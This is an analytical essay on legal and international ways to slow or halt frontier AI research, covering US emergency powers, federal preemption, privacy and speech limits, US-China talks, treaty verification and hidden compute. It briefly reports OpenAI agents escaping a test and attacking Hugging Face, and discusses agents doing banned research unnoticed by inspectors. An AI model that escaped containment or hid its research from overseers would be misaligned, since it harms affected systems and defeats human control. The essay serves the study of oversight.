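In Europe, lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's duties begin before a company puts a model on the market. But companies that sign the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice agree to assess and reduce the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Loss of control is one of the four risks the chapter lists. However, signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A signatory does most of the assessment itself, and it may use a new model for AI research on the day training ends if it judges the risk acceptable.

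## Legal obstacles to controlling deployed models

A company can challenge a limit on its models in court, and so can its customers. They may argue that the agency had no authority to impose the limit, that federal law overrides the state law behind it, or that it violates privacy, free speech or property rights. Courts have decided few cases about AI, so both sides rely heavily on older rulings about steel, pork, pesticides and email.

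### Acting without Congress

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's August post disputed its view that the US government could already order companies to slow down, arguing that no existing statute explicitly mentions limits on training runs, capabilities or the division of computing power. A president needs legal authority to give such an order. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War.

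The Defense Production Act comes closest to authorizing these controls. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defense. The government could argue that data centers are facilities and reserve some of their computing power for security work, which would leave less for AI research. During the Korean War, officials used the Act to limit how much steel, copper and aluminum went into civilian goods. The commenter is therefore not quite right that using it to make data centers do less would be a novel reversal of a law Congress wrote to make factories produce more. But the wartime limits saved metal for weapons, while a cap meant only to slow research would save nothing for defense. A waiting period doesn't allocate anything either. The Act gives firmer support for reporting rules, since it also lets the president demand information from industry.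 Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on it to require reports on large training runs.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency that stems wholly or largely from abroad. It is therefore better suited to restricting foreign customers' use of a model than an American company's own research. The act also exempts "informational materials" that cross borders, which might include a model's answers. In 2020, federal judges relied partly on this exemption to block restrictions on TikTok.

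In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. The commenter sees the case as a warning about the "major questions" doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on that doctrine, but the ruling still makes it risky to use general words in an old statute to justify a limit on AI research.

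Even with a statute, an agency usually has to publish a draft rule and answer public comments, which the commenter says takes 12 to 24 months. The commenter expects the whole process, from the first work on a bill to an enforceable rule, to take four to six years. That seems too pessimistic for an emergency, because Congress has passed laws within days of a crisis and agencies can skip the comment period for good cause.

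Existing law can do more to hold companies to their own promises. If Anthropic told investors that it had observed its 14-day wait when it hadn't, it could face a securities fraud case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against companies that deceive consumers. Neither would help against a company that made no promise or openly dropped one.

### An emergency power written by Congress

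The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would supply much of the missing authority. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover only certain users or purposes, so the secretary could forbid a company to use a model for AI research while letting hospitals keep using it.

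The procedure has two stages. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and needs only a preliminary judgment. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after making new findings. Each violation could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

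This would be a great improvement on the June export order, which *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) criticizes for its doubtful legal basis and lack of due process. However, the FRONTIER Act would allow only constitutional claims in court before a final order. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended before a judge heard any other objection. The government's best defense of this limit is that a judge who paused an order during a real emergency could do irreversible harm.

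The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government might avoid the clause by giving another reason for the restriction, such as keeping a model from foreign spies. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

The emergency power would not authorize a permanent compute cap. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, so fast research alone doesn't qualify. The secretary could ban the use of one dangerous model in research for 90 days at a time, which would work somewhat like a waiting period. Congress would have to add a separate power to require a waiting period for every new model.

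### Federal law against state law

Federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Congress has to pass the federal law or authorize the agency that makes it, so a president can't cancel a state statute by executive order alone.

The Trump administration has tried several indirect ways to block state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 order that created a task force to challenge these laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override state laws that conflict with them, such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law. xAI and the Justice Department sued over the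 Colorado law, but the state replaced it in May before any court ruled.

The federal theory could succeed against a state law that requires something a federal statute forbids. It is weak against a cap on AI research, because no federal statute sets a different limit or protects a company's right to unlimited research. A new act of Congress is therefore a greater threat to SB 27 than this theory is.

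The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would for three years block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Its definition of development covers what a developer does with a model before deployment, including training, testing and deciding whether to release it. Bullock expects judges to look at what a state law does as well as how it is worded. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk, because the ban in effect controlled how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law regulated. Likewise, California could not protect a limit on training from the Act simply by describing it as a condition for selling the finished model.

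The later FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports.

| Part of SB 27 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | Blocked for three years | Probably survives |
| Waiting period | Probably blocked for three years | Probably survives |
| Monthly reports | Probably blocked for three years | Probably blocked |
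| Outside verification | Probably blocked for three years | Probably blocked |

California could limit a company's research but could not require the reports and audits needed to check compliance. SB 27's stated purpose, keeping AI under human control, makes it hard for the state to argue that figures on computing power don't concern "catastrophic risk" as the bill defines it. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as targets of the clause, so "new" duties apparently include ones already in force.

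Supporters of preemption want to spare companies from having to follow fifty sets of state rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the draft, argues that a patchwork of state laws would help China and do little for consumers. Bullock agrees that only the federal government has the staff and expertise for serious regulation, but he still calls the draft harmful on balance. Congress passes AI laws much less easily than states do, so a weak federal law could block stronger state laws just as the danger grows.

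According to Broadband Breakfast, on November 19 Trahan proposed a compromise called "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would stand. That would probably save all of SB 27, but someone would have to decide what counts as more protective. For example, a state audit that exposed trade secrets to thieves might make things worse. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a different Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws. None of these bills has passed, and any that Congress wants to pursue must start again in January.

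### One state and a national industry

A company could still argue that California cannot set AI policy for the whole country. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not discriminate against outside businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily.

California has a good precedent in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though nearly all the pork came from elsewhere and most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. It rejected a general rule against state laws with large effects outside the state.

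But the pork law applied to sales in California, while SB 27 would limit research, which might take place in a Texas data center on a model the company had not yet sold. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the Court struck down an Illinois law that could block company takeovers even when the shareholders lived elsewhere. A developer could argue that a cap on its worldwide computing power resembles the Illinois law more than the pork law.

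California can argue that it is regulating companies that have their headquarters, managers and researchers in the state. This argument is strong for OpenAI or Anthropic, but weak for a developer based elsewhere that only sells subscriptions in California. If states set different caps, a company could comply with all of them by obeying the strictest. The strictest state would then effectively set national policy, which may bother judges more than the cost to companies. A law limited to companies with substantial research operations in California would be easier to defend.

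### When a provider reads customers' messages

The legal risk of screening depends on whether the provider chooses to do it, the government requires it, or the government receives the results.

The main federal limits on voluntary screening by providers are the Wiretap Act, which forbids intercepting a message without consent or another exception, and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts when certain providers may disclose customers' messages. Neither is much of an obstacle to a chatbot company that runs a classifier on its own service, because users agree to its terms and the company is arguably a party to the conversation.

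A cloud host that scans conversations with another company's chatbot faces more legal risk. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge allowed a suit under California's wiretap law to proceed over a Google AI tool that processed other companies' customer-service calls. The judge found it sufficient at that stage that Google was able to use the conversations for its own purposes. A host can reduce this risk by using the messages only for screening and making sure the application tells its users about the screening.

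The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, applies to the government and to private parties acting for it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railroads as government searches because federal rules required or strongly encouraged them. A law that ordered every AI company to search all conversations for signs of crime could make those searches government searches too.

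Federal law requires online companies to report child abuse images they know about, but not to search for them. Most appeals courts have therefore treated a company's own scanning as a private search, which the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict. But in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled that an investigator needed a warrant to open email attachments that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. So the government shouldn't assume that an official can read a whole conversation without a warrant because an AI classifier flagged it.

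A law could require companies to report threats they know about without requiring them to search for any. Such a law would be easy to defend, but it would give companies a reason not to look. A better compromise might be to require safeguards that automatically block dangerous answers and send nothing to the state. Supporters could compare this to a safety feature, since no official would learn what the user asked. Opponents would reply that the software still searches private messages on the government's orders. Courts have not settled whether screening chatbot messages this way is a government search.

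Giving logs to the government is riskiest when they contain users' messages. Under *United States v. Miller* (1976), people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they give to a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to extend this rule to long-term phone location records, and chatbot conversations can reveal at least as much about a person. A warrant is therefore the safest way for the government to obtain these conversations, except in emergencies that threaten someone's life.

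Totals of computing power are much less sensitive, but under *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a business must normally have a chance to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker when officials demand its records. Surprise inspections are easier to justify in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms and mining, and courts have not added AI to that group. A law could let inspectors preserve the records immediately while a judge considered the company's objection.

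### European data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal ground for every use of personal data. A provider that screens messages voluntarily would usually claim a "legitimate interest" in preventing misuse, which it must weigh against its users' privacy. The provider must also limit what it collects and how long it keeps the data. The regulation gives extra protection to health data, and a biology classifier will inevitably process some when users ask about their health.

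A law that required companies to log everyone's conversations would be harder to defend in court. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep records of nearly everyone's calls and emails, even though the records excluded their contents. Later rulings allow governments to require such general record-keeping for a limited time in response to a serious threat to national security. A government could invoke this exception for AI, but it would need evidence that the threat was present or foreseeable. Rules that required companies to keep only flagged conversations, or to keep all conversations for a short time, would be legally safer.

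Shared blacklists could also breach EU limits on automated decisions. In its *SCHUFA* judgment (2023), the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. If several AI companies automatically rejected anyone flagged by another company's classifier, a wrongly flagged user could argue that the flag was itself an automated decision. The human checks and appeals that such sharing needs anyway would reduce this risk. EU law also restricts transfers of personal data to foreign authorities, so a California regulator that demanded all of a company's logs could force it to break European law. Asking only for totals avoids most of this conflict.

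### Free speech for answers, research and weights

The First Amendment limits only the government, so a company may refuse almost any request without violating a user's right to free speech. A law that forced the company to refuse might violate the rights of the company, which decides what its model may say, or of users, who have a right to receive information.

Courts have not settled whether chatbot answers count as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that they do. Even if they do, the government can still restrict some of them. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving training or expert advice to foreign terrorist groups. A ban on detailed help with biological weapons would be much easier to defend than one on "dangerous biology",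 which would also keep students and journalists from getting answers.

Informal government pressure on AI companies may also be unlawful. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) confirmed that officials may not threaten a private company to suppress someone else's speech. The draft Great American AI Act would require a study of how the government pressures AI companies to limit expression, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. If officials issued written orders and published their reasons, it would be easier to distinguish safety measures from censorship.

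Companies could also claim that a compute cap restricts research, which produces ideas and publications. They could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), which treated creating and sharing information as speech. A government would answer that a cap limits how machines are used, much as laboratory rules limit experiments with pathogens, and leaves everyone free to discuss and publish ideas. The government's argument is better, as long as the cap doesn't single out research because of the opinions it might support.

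A ban on publishing weights is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge because it directly restricts publication. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court accepted that code is speech but upheld limits on a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the limits targeted what the program did. Few people can read anything in billions of weights, so a rule based on a model's tested abilities would have a reasonable chance of being upheld.

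Disclosure rules can also violate free speech by forcing companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of two California laws, one requiring social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech, and the other requiring websites to assess whether their design could expose children to harmful material. The computing power figures required by SB 27 are plain facts, so California can defend them more easily than AB 1's risk assessments, which require more opinion. The state would do better to ask for test results and incident records than for a company's view of how dangerous its model is.

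### Trade secrets and auditors

An auditor who can check whether a job counts as AI research may also learn a training method worth billions. Companies can argue that forcing them to reveal it amounts to taking their property, for which the Constitution requires compensation.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets in pesticide data were property. It found that a company could have a claim if the government disclosed data it had promised to keep secret, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing the government might disclose it. Regulators can therefore set conditions in advance, within limits. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), an appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies publish their ingredients brand by brand.

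Under these cases, requiring confidential audits is fairly safe legally, but forcing companies to publish is risky. The AI Futures Project's proposal that companies publish most of their required safety research, including the code, could face this objection as well as a free speech claim. The proposal would also let companies donate computing power to outside safety groups instead, which weakens both challenges because a company could comply without revealing anything.

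The FRONTIER Act would give licensed outside assessors unredacted records at any time but let companies remove trade secrets from public versions. It would also exempt the assessors' reports from federal freedom-of-information requests. The assessors would have to disclose their funding and avoid conflicts of interest. A rule against working for a rival soon afterwards would also help protect trade secrets, since assessors would still know the training methods they had seen.

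Auditors need a legal right of access because a company can withdraw voluntary access just when an audit becomes inconvenient. Commenters on the AI Futures Project's post compare such a right to banking law, which lets examiners arrive unannounced. Whistleblowers also need legal protection. Bullock points out that the draft Great American AI Act protects employees who report a violation of federal law, but not those who report dangerous research that is legal.

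### Developer, host or application maker?

Suppose a hospital buys a scheduling assistant from a startup that fine-tuned a developer's model and runs it through a cloud company. The assistant then starts attacking other computers. The startup knows the customer, the cloud company controls the chips, and the developer knows the model best. A law that puts every duty on the developer would require it to read conversations it may never receive.

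Ansari cites Kontosis's argument that the EU's AI Act covers the duties of model developers at length but leaves responsibility for later harms largely unresolved. He also cites Williams and colleagues, who propose starting with voluntary guidance and duties on developers before regulating the firms that adapt their models. This approach protects small companies, but it doesn't work when the original developer has published the weights and no longer controls them.

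It would be better to divide duties according to what each company controls. The application maker would identify customers and report incidents, the host would keep records and stop jobs when ordered, and the developer would test the model and supply safety tools. Contracts could move some of this work between them, but each company would remain responsible for the tasks that only it can do. A company that changed a model enough to remove its safeguards would take on the developer's duties.

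The FRONTIER Act would address part of this problem. An emergency order would cover fine-tuned versions of the named model and later models trained substantially on that model's answers. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acts together with the developer. A cloud company under contract to the developer would clearly have to comply. But a host that had downloaded public weights and never dealt with the developer could argue that it was acting alone. The bill should name such hosts.

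### Foreign providers and stranded customers

A government can write a rule for a foreign provider much more easily than it can enforce one. EU data protection law covers foreign companies that offer services to people in Europe. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered limits on DeepSeek's chatbot, after the company had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.

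When a provider is abroad and out of reach, regulators have to work through companies they can reach, such as app stores, payment firms and cloud hosts. The US can also restrict technology from rival countries. The Commerce Department banned sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024, and in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban. These measures can block a foreign service, but they can't stop people from running copies of its model that they have already downloaded. Requiring foreign providers to appoint a local representative with assets in the country would let courts fine that representative.

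Customers have little legal protection when the government orders a model withdrawn. In *Omnia Commercial v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court refused to compensate a buyer who lost a valuable contract when the government took a steel company's entire output for the First World War. The Court reasoned that the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A company that depends on a withdrawn model would probably be refused compensation too, and its contract may excuse the developer from paying damages for obeying an official order.

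The FRONTIER Act would give the developer a hearing but not its customers. Hearing from thousands of customers could delay an urgent order, but suddenly withdrawing a model could itself endanger people if a hospital or power company relied on it. The bill already lets the secretary limit an order to certain uses and set a timetable for compliance. It could also require the secretary to consider essential services and, where safe, let them switch to an older model. Customers should still keep a backup, because an emergency may leave no time for exceptions.

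### Drafting around the objections

| Control | Strongest legal objection | Drafting that would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Required screening of messages | It turns companies into government searchers | Require automatic safeguards, and warrants before officials read messages |
| Shared warnings about users | Automated errors can shut innocent people out | Require independent human review and an appeal |
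| Required refusals | They restrict speech | Name specific, severe harms and exempt general information |
| Emergency halt | The agency lacks clear authority or denies due process | Pass an explicit statute with written reasons, short deadlines and early court review |
| Federal compute cap or waiting period | No existing statute clearly allows it | Have Congress authorize each limit and define AI research |
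| State compute cap or waiting period | Federal law overrides it, or it regulates business elsewhere | Protect stricter state laws in the federal statute, and cover companies with research operations in the state |
| Public reports | They force companies to give opinions or reveal secrets | Ask for facts and totals, and allow justified redactions |
| Embedded evaluators | They expose trade secrets | Guarantee access by law, with confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules |
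| Limits on publishing weights | They suppress speech | Base the limits on tested dangerous abilities, with prompt court review |
| Orders to cloud hosts | The host is not the developer | Give hosts their own duty to stop a named model |

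## International agreements and competition with China

Even a limit upheld in court binds only the companies that the government imposing it can reach. The most common objection to slowing AI research in the United States is that Chinese companies would carry on and take the lead. The strength of this objection depends on how large the American lead is and how fast Chinese companies could advance without new American models to learn from.

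### How long the US could slow down alone

The AI Futures Project would prefer an agreement with China but thinks the US should start alone if it has to. It estimates that China is now four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because Chinese developers would have little new to copy. These estimates imply that Chinese progress would slow to between one-third and two-thirds of its current speed.

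The lead would last longer if US companies slowed down instead of stopping. Count the lead in months of progress at today's pace, and each country's speed as a fraction of that pace:

time until China catches up = lead ÷ (China's speed − US speed)

Suppose the US leads China by six months and Chinese companies slow to half of today's pace. If the US halts, China catches up in 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 months. If US companies continue at a third of today's pace, China needs 6 ÷ (1/2 − 1/3) = 36 months. But Chinese companies would then have more to copy than if the US had halted, and if that kept them at 60% of today's pace, they would catch up in under two years.

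Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI, they think a US pause might gain around six months. That is about the size of the current American lead, so they seem to assume that Chinese companies would barely slow down. There is little evidence either way, because Chinese companies have not yet had to work without a stream of new American models. The size of the lead is also uncertain, because American companies keep their strongest models private.

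The AI Futures Project also doubts that racing would preserve the US lead. US companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, so China might have a copy of the first superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. Slowing research could leave the US further ahead when the lead matters most, provided that companies use the time to improve security. The group adds that the US could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. But American officials would first have to know how good China's unreleased models were, and companies that had halted would need time to restart.

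The Trump administration is closer to the view that any slowdown is dangerous. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's view that American labs must keep their lead, as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. The best argument for this view is the possibility of recursive self-improvement. If each model speeds up work on the next, a country that falls three months behind could fall further behind in ability every month. However, recursive self-improvement would also make an unrestrained race more dangerous for the winner, because its models would improve fastest just when its researchers had the least time to check them. Competition with China is therefore a good reason not to halt alone for several years, but a much weaker reason not to accept a delay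 of a few months.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI, but not about slowing it down. On September 20, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the countries alert each other to AI incidents. He left chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first dialogue on AI during that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

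Later that week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The two announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

The incident channel could help when a model gets out of control. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a quick warning could keep Beijing from mistaking the attack for an act of the US government. The Chinese company would also know what to look for. But such a warning can come only after the escape. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. Trump said in September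 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

China's public statements are friendly but general. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun says that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and is willing to keep talking to the US. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control". Neither statement takes a position on slowing AI research.

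In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This could be the most useful part of the talks, because an agreement based on what models can do would need tests that both countries accept. Nine days later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and expect to meet again in Miami in December.

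### A treaty that permits inference

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go much further than anything the governments have discussed. The US and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council, which could later admit other powerful countries. China may not like this arrangement, since it prefers the United Nations. The coalition would locate the world's AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones as factories made them. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt their AI projects if necessary.

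| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The upper limit is less than a third of the compute DeepSeek used to train R1. The draft would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to enforce. The council could change the thresholds, and would need to, because better methods keep increasing what small training runs can achieve.

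People could keep using existing models, since the aim is to stop AI from becoming more dangerous while keeping its current benefits. Inspectors would start by checking whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. But the draft leaves open how hard it would be to monitor inference for dangerous uses.

That gap matters more now than in 2025. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop AI progress before models could automate AI research. Since then, OpenAI's agents have begun to complete many short research tasks without help. If governments signed the treaty today and let companies run any existing model, thousands of agents could do banned research on chips that inspectors had approved.

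The cap on training would still limit what those agents could achieve, because they could test their ideas only on small models. But a company could train a model with a billion weights on 1.6 trillion tokens without telling anybody, because by the usual rule of thumb this takes just under 10²² FLOP. A model that size is large enough for useful experiments, and the methods that worked could make every later model under the cap stronger.

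The draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the research ban, but people will know less about the work as agents do more of it. Inspectors would therefore have to examine what the agents were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research, which is difficult. The treaty could instead forbid using models above a certain ability for AI research, which would at least narrow what inspectors had to look for.

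Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement would give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets and hurt financial markets, and that governments don't yet have the political will for it. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the risk is far lower would have little reason to sign.

### Refitted data centers or inspectors in the office

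*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown, proposes refitting data centers so that they can run models but not train large ones, and requiring companies to publish all their AI research. Publication makes cheating harder, and the US gives up less by publishing if Chinese spies would have obtained the research anyway.

The refit has to be ready before a crisis makes governments want it. The group thinks that if two governments agreed to a slowdown without preparation, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while, because neither could quickly prove what its chips were doing. A shutdown would cut off AI services to hospitals and businesses as well as researchers. After a refit, auditors would still have to check whether the models were doing AI research.

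Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that governments could start much sooner by sending human inspectors. Under their proposed "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could walk through data centers, question employees, and read messages, code and job logs, but could not change anything. AI systems would help them search the records.

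To control AI research, the inspectors would pick out the jobs using the most computing power and check whether they were meant to improve capabilities. They could also monitor how much computing power went to internal inference, limit how long agents worked alone, and make sure no agent started a training run by itself. Because they could see the training data, they could allow further training for medicine, for example, while forbidding it for general programming.

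Starting with the largest jobs is sensible, but inspectors could miss many small ones. Suppose a company has a million chips and the jobs that inspectors review use 90% of them. At the rate SemiAnalysis measured for Kimi K3, the other 100,000 chips could run more than 100,000 agents, each in a job too small to attract attention. Inspectors would need to count related jobs together and check a random sample of the rest.

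The harder question is whether either government would let the other's inspectors in. Choussat and Khoja argue that this would do little harm, because AI companies' secrets are already easy to steal through bribed employees or cyberattacks. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a spy gets some of the secrets, often late, whereas an inspector with full access would get nearly all of them immediately. As long as the US was ahead, it would give up more than China. Inspectors would also learn a data center's layout and weak points, which would help with sabotage.

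Proponents of inspecting AI computing compare their plan with the nuclear inspections in which Americans and Russians counted warheads at each other's bases. Those inspections show that rivals can accept intrusive monitoring. But a warhead is easy to recognize and stays the same between visits, while an inspector reading a log of AI computing jobs has to work out what each job is for.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will run secret work on the same kinds of chips as everyone else, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. It therefore proposes special hardware and a shared facility that would confirm that a computation obeyed the rules without revealing its contents. The report concludes that rules on data-center computing can't be verified today but could be after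 five years of serious effort. Even then, it expects only limited success in verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons, because they move around and armies won't let rivals examine them.

| Proposal | Who inspects | What they see | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A technical body, plus the US and China separately | How chips in monitored facilities are used | Built up in stages |
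| Plan A, from the AI Futures Project | Auditors inside the companies | Refitted data centers and all AI research | Must start before an agreement; by another estimate, a refit could take under a year |
| Choussat and Khoja | American and Chinese inspectors | Almost everything in the company | Fast, with no new technology |
| *Verification for International AI Governance* | Countries check each other, largely through hardware | Whether computations obey the rules | A few years |

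These plans could follow one another, with inspectors starting work while engineers build the hardware, then giving up some of their access as the hardware becomes reliable. A fixed date for reducing that access might also make an agreement easier for both governments to accept.

### Finding hidden chips

None of these inspections covers data centers the inspectors don't know about. Choussat and Khoja propose requiring the main chip makers to hand over production and sales records, comparing the totals with the chips inspectors have found, and using satellite images and electricity data to look for the rest. Scher and colleagues would add intelligence work, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one country demands to see a suspicious site. The Oxford report also relies on satellites and spies, mainly to estimate how much computing and power equipment a country has. The AI Futures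 Project calls unmonitored chips "dark compute" and wants governments to keep them from accumulating before an agreement begins.

Suppose the records list 10 million chips and inspectors find 9.9 million. The missing 100,000 could do about 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, a hundred times the draft treaty's cap on a training run. Some of the missing chips would be broken, scrapped or resold without paperwork, so the gap alone wouldn't prove cheating.

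Electricity use would help reveal a project of that size. At roughly 0.7 kilowatts each, 100,000 chips draw about 70 megawatts before cooling, as much as a small city. But 1,000 chips draw only 700 kilowatts, which an ordinary factory could use, and they could still reach the treaty's cap in a month. The Oxford report assumes that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, a government could divide the 100,000 chips among a hundred such factories, and satellites would be much less useful for finding them.

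Sales records also become less reliable as China makes more of its own chips. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s while it tried to build up its own industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. So for now, foreign chip makers' records are a good guide to China's best chips. Once Chinese factories supply most of them, American inspectors will need access to those factories as well. Inspectors will probably be able to find a secret project big enough to compete with the leading companies, but not a small project that trains modest models or runs a stolen model.

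### If the agreement collapses

After a long slowdown, AI could advance extremely fast once the agreement ended and the race resumed. Companies might keep buying chips even though the agreement barred them from using most of those chips for research, and researchers might save up ideas they weren't allowed to test. The AI Futures Project calls this buildup "dry tinder".

Suppose an agreement lets a company use only 5% of its chips for capability research. The company starts with a million chips and doubles its fleet every year for three years, so it ends up with 8 million, 400,000 of them doing research. If the agreement then collapses and the company raises the research share to 64%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, it will have 5.1 million research chips, nearly 13 times as many as before. Under the equation Tadepalli uses, software progress would be about three times as fast even with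 the same researchers. It would be faster still if some of the chips ran additional AI researchers, and the company could also apply three years of saved ideas at once. Chips that serve customers also add to the danger, because a company can reassign them to research.

*AI 2040* proposes a remedy called "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country would be able to destroy the other's chips if the agreement broke down, so neither could leave with a huge fleet intact. This depends heavily on finding hidden chips, because a government with a large secret reserve might gain by breaking the agreement and leaving its rival with nothing. A false alarm would also be extremely expensive, and could cut off everyone who relied on the chips for ordinary work.

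Inference-only data centers are a less drastic protection. A company that wanted to resume large training runs would first have to replace its cables, and inspectors could warn the other country when that work began. The agreement could also require a country to give notice before withdrawing. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles required six months' notice. Neither measure would stop a company from immediately using more of its inference capacity for AI research.

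An agreement would need a separate way to deal with research that countries save to use after it ends. The MIRI draft would ban dangerous research, which would leave fewer ideas to save if inspectors could enforce the ban. Plan A would have all research published, which would keep either country from building up a secret advantage. However, both could use the published methods as soon as the agreement ended, and so could countries that never signed it.

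If one country expelled the inspectors, Choussat and Khoja think the other could still slow it with export controls, sabotage of key chip suppliers or cyberattacks on its training runs. Export controls are the safest of these, though they don't affect chips the country already has. Sabotage is a poor basis for an agreement, and Choussat and Khoja warn that retaliatory sabotage could grow into a wider conflict.

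Governments could also limit the number of new chips to keep the reserve from growing so large. The AI Futures Project lists the supply of computing power as one possible target of a slowdown. Limiting new chips would make a collapse less dangerous but, unlike a cap on research alone, would leave less computing power for customers and safety research.
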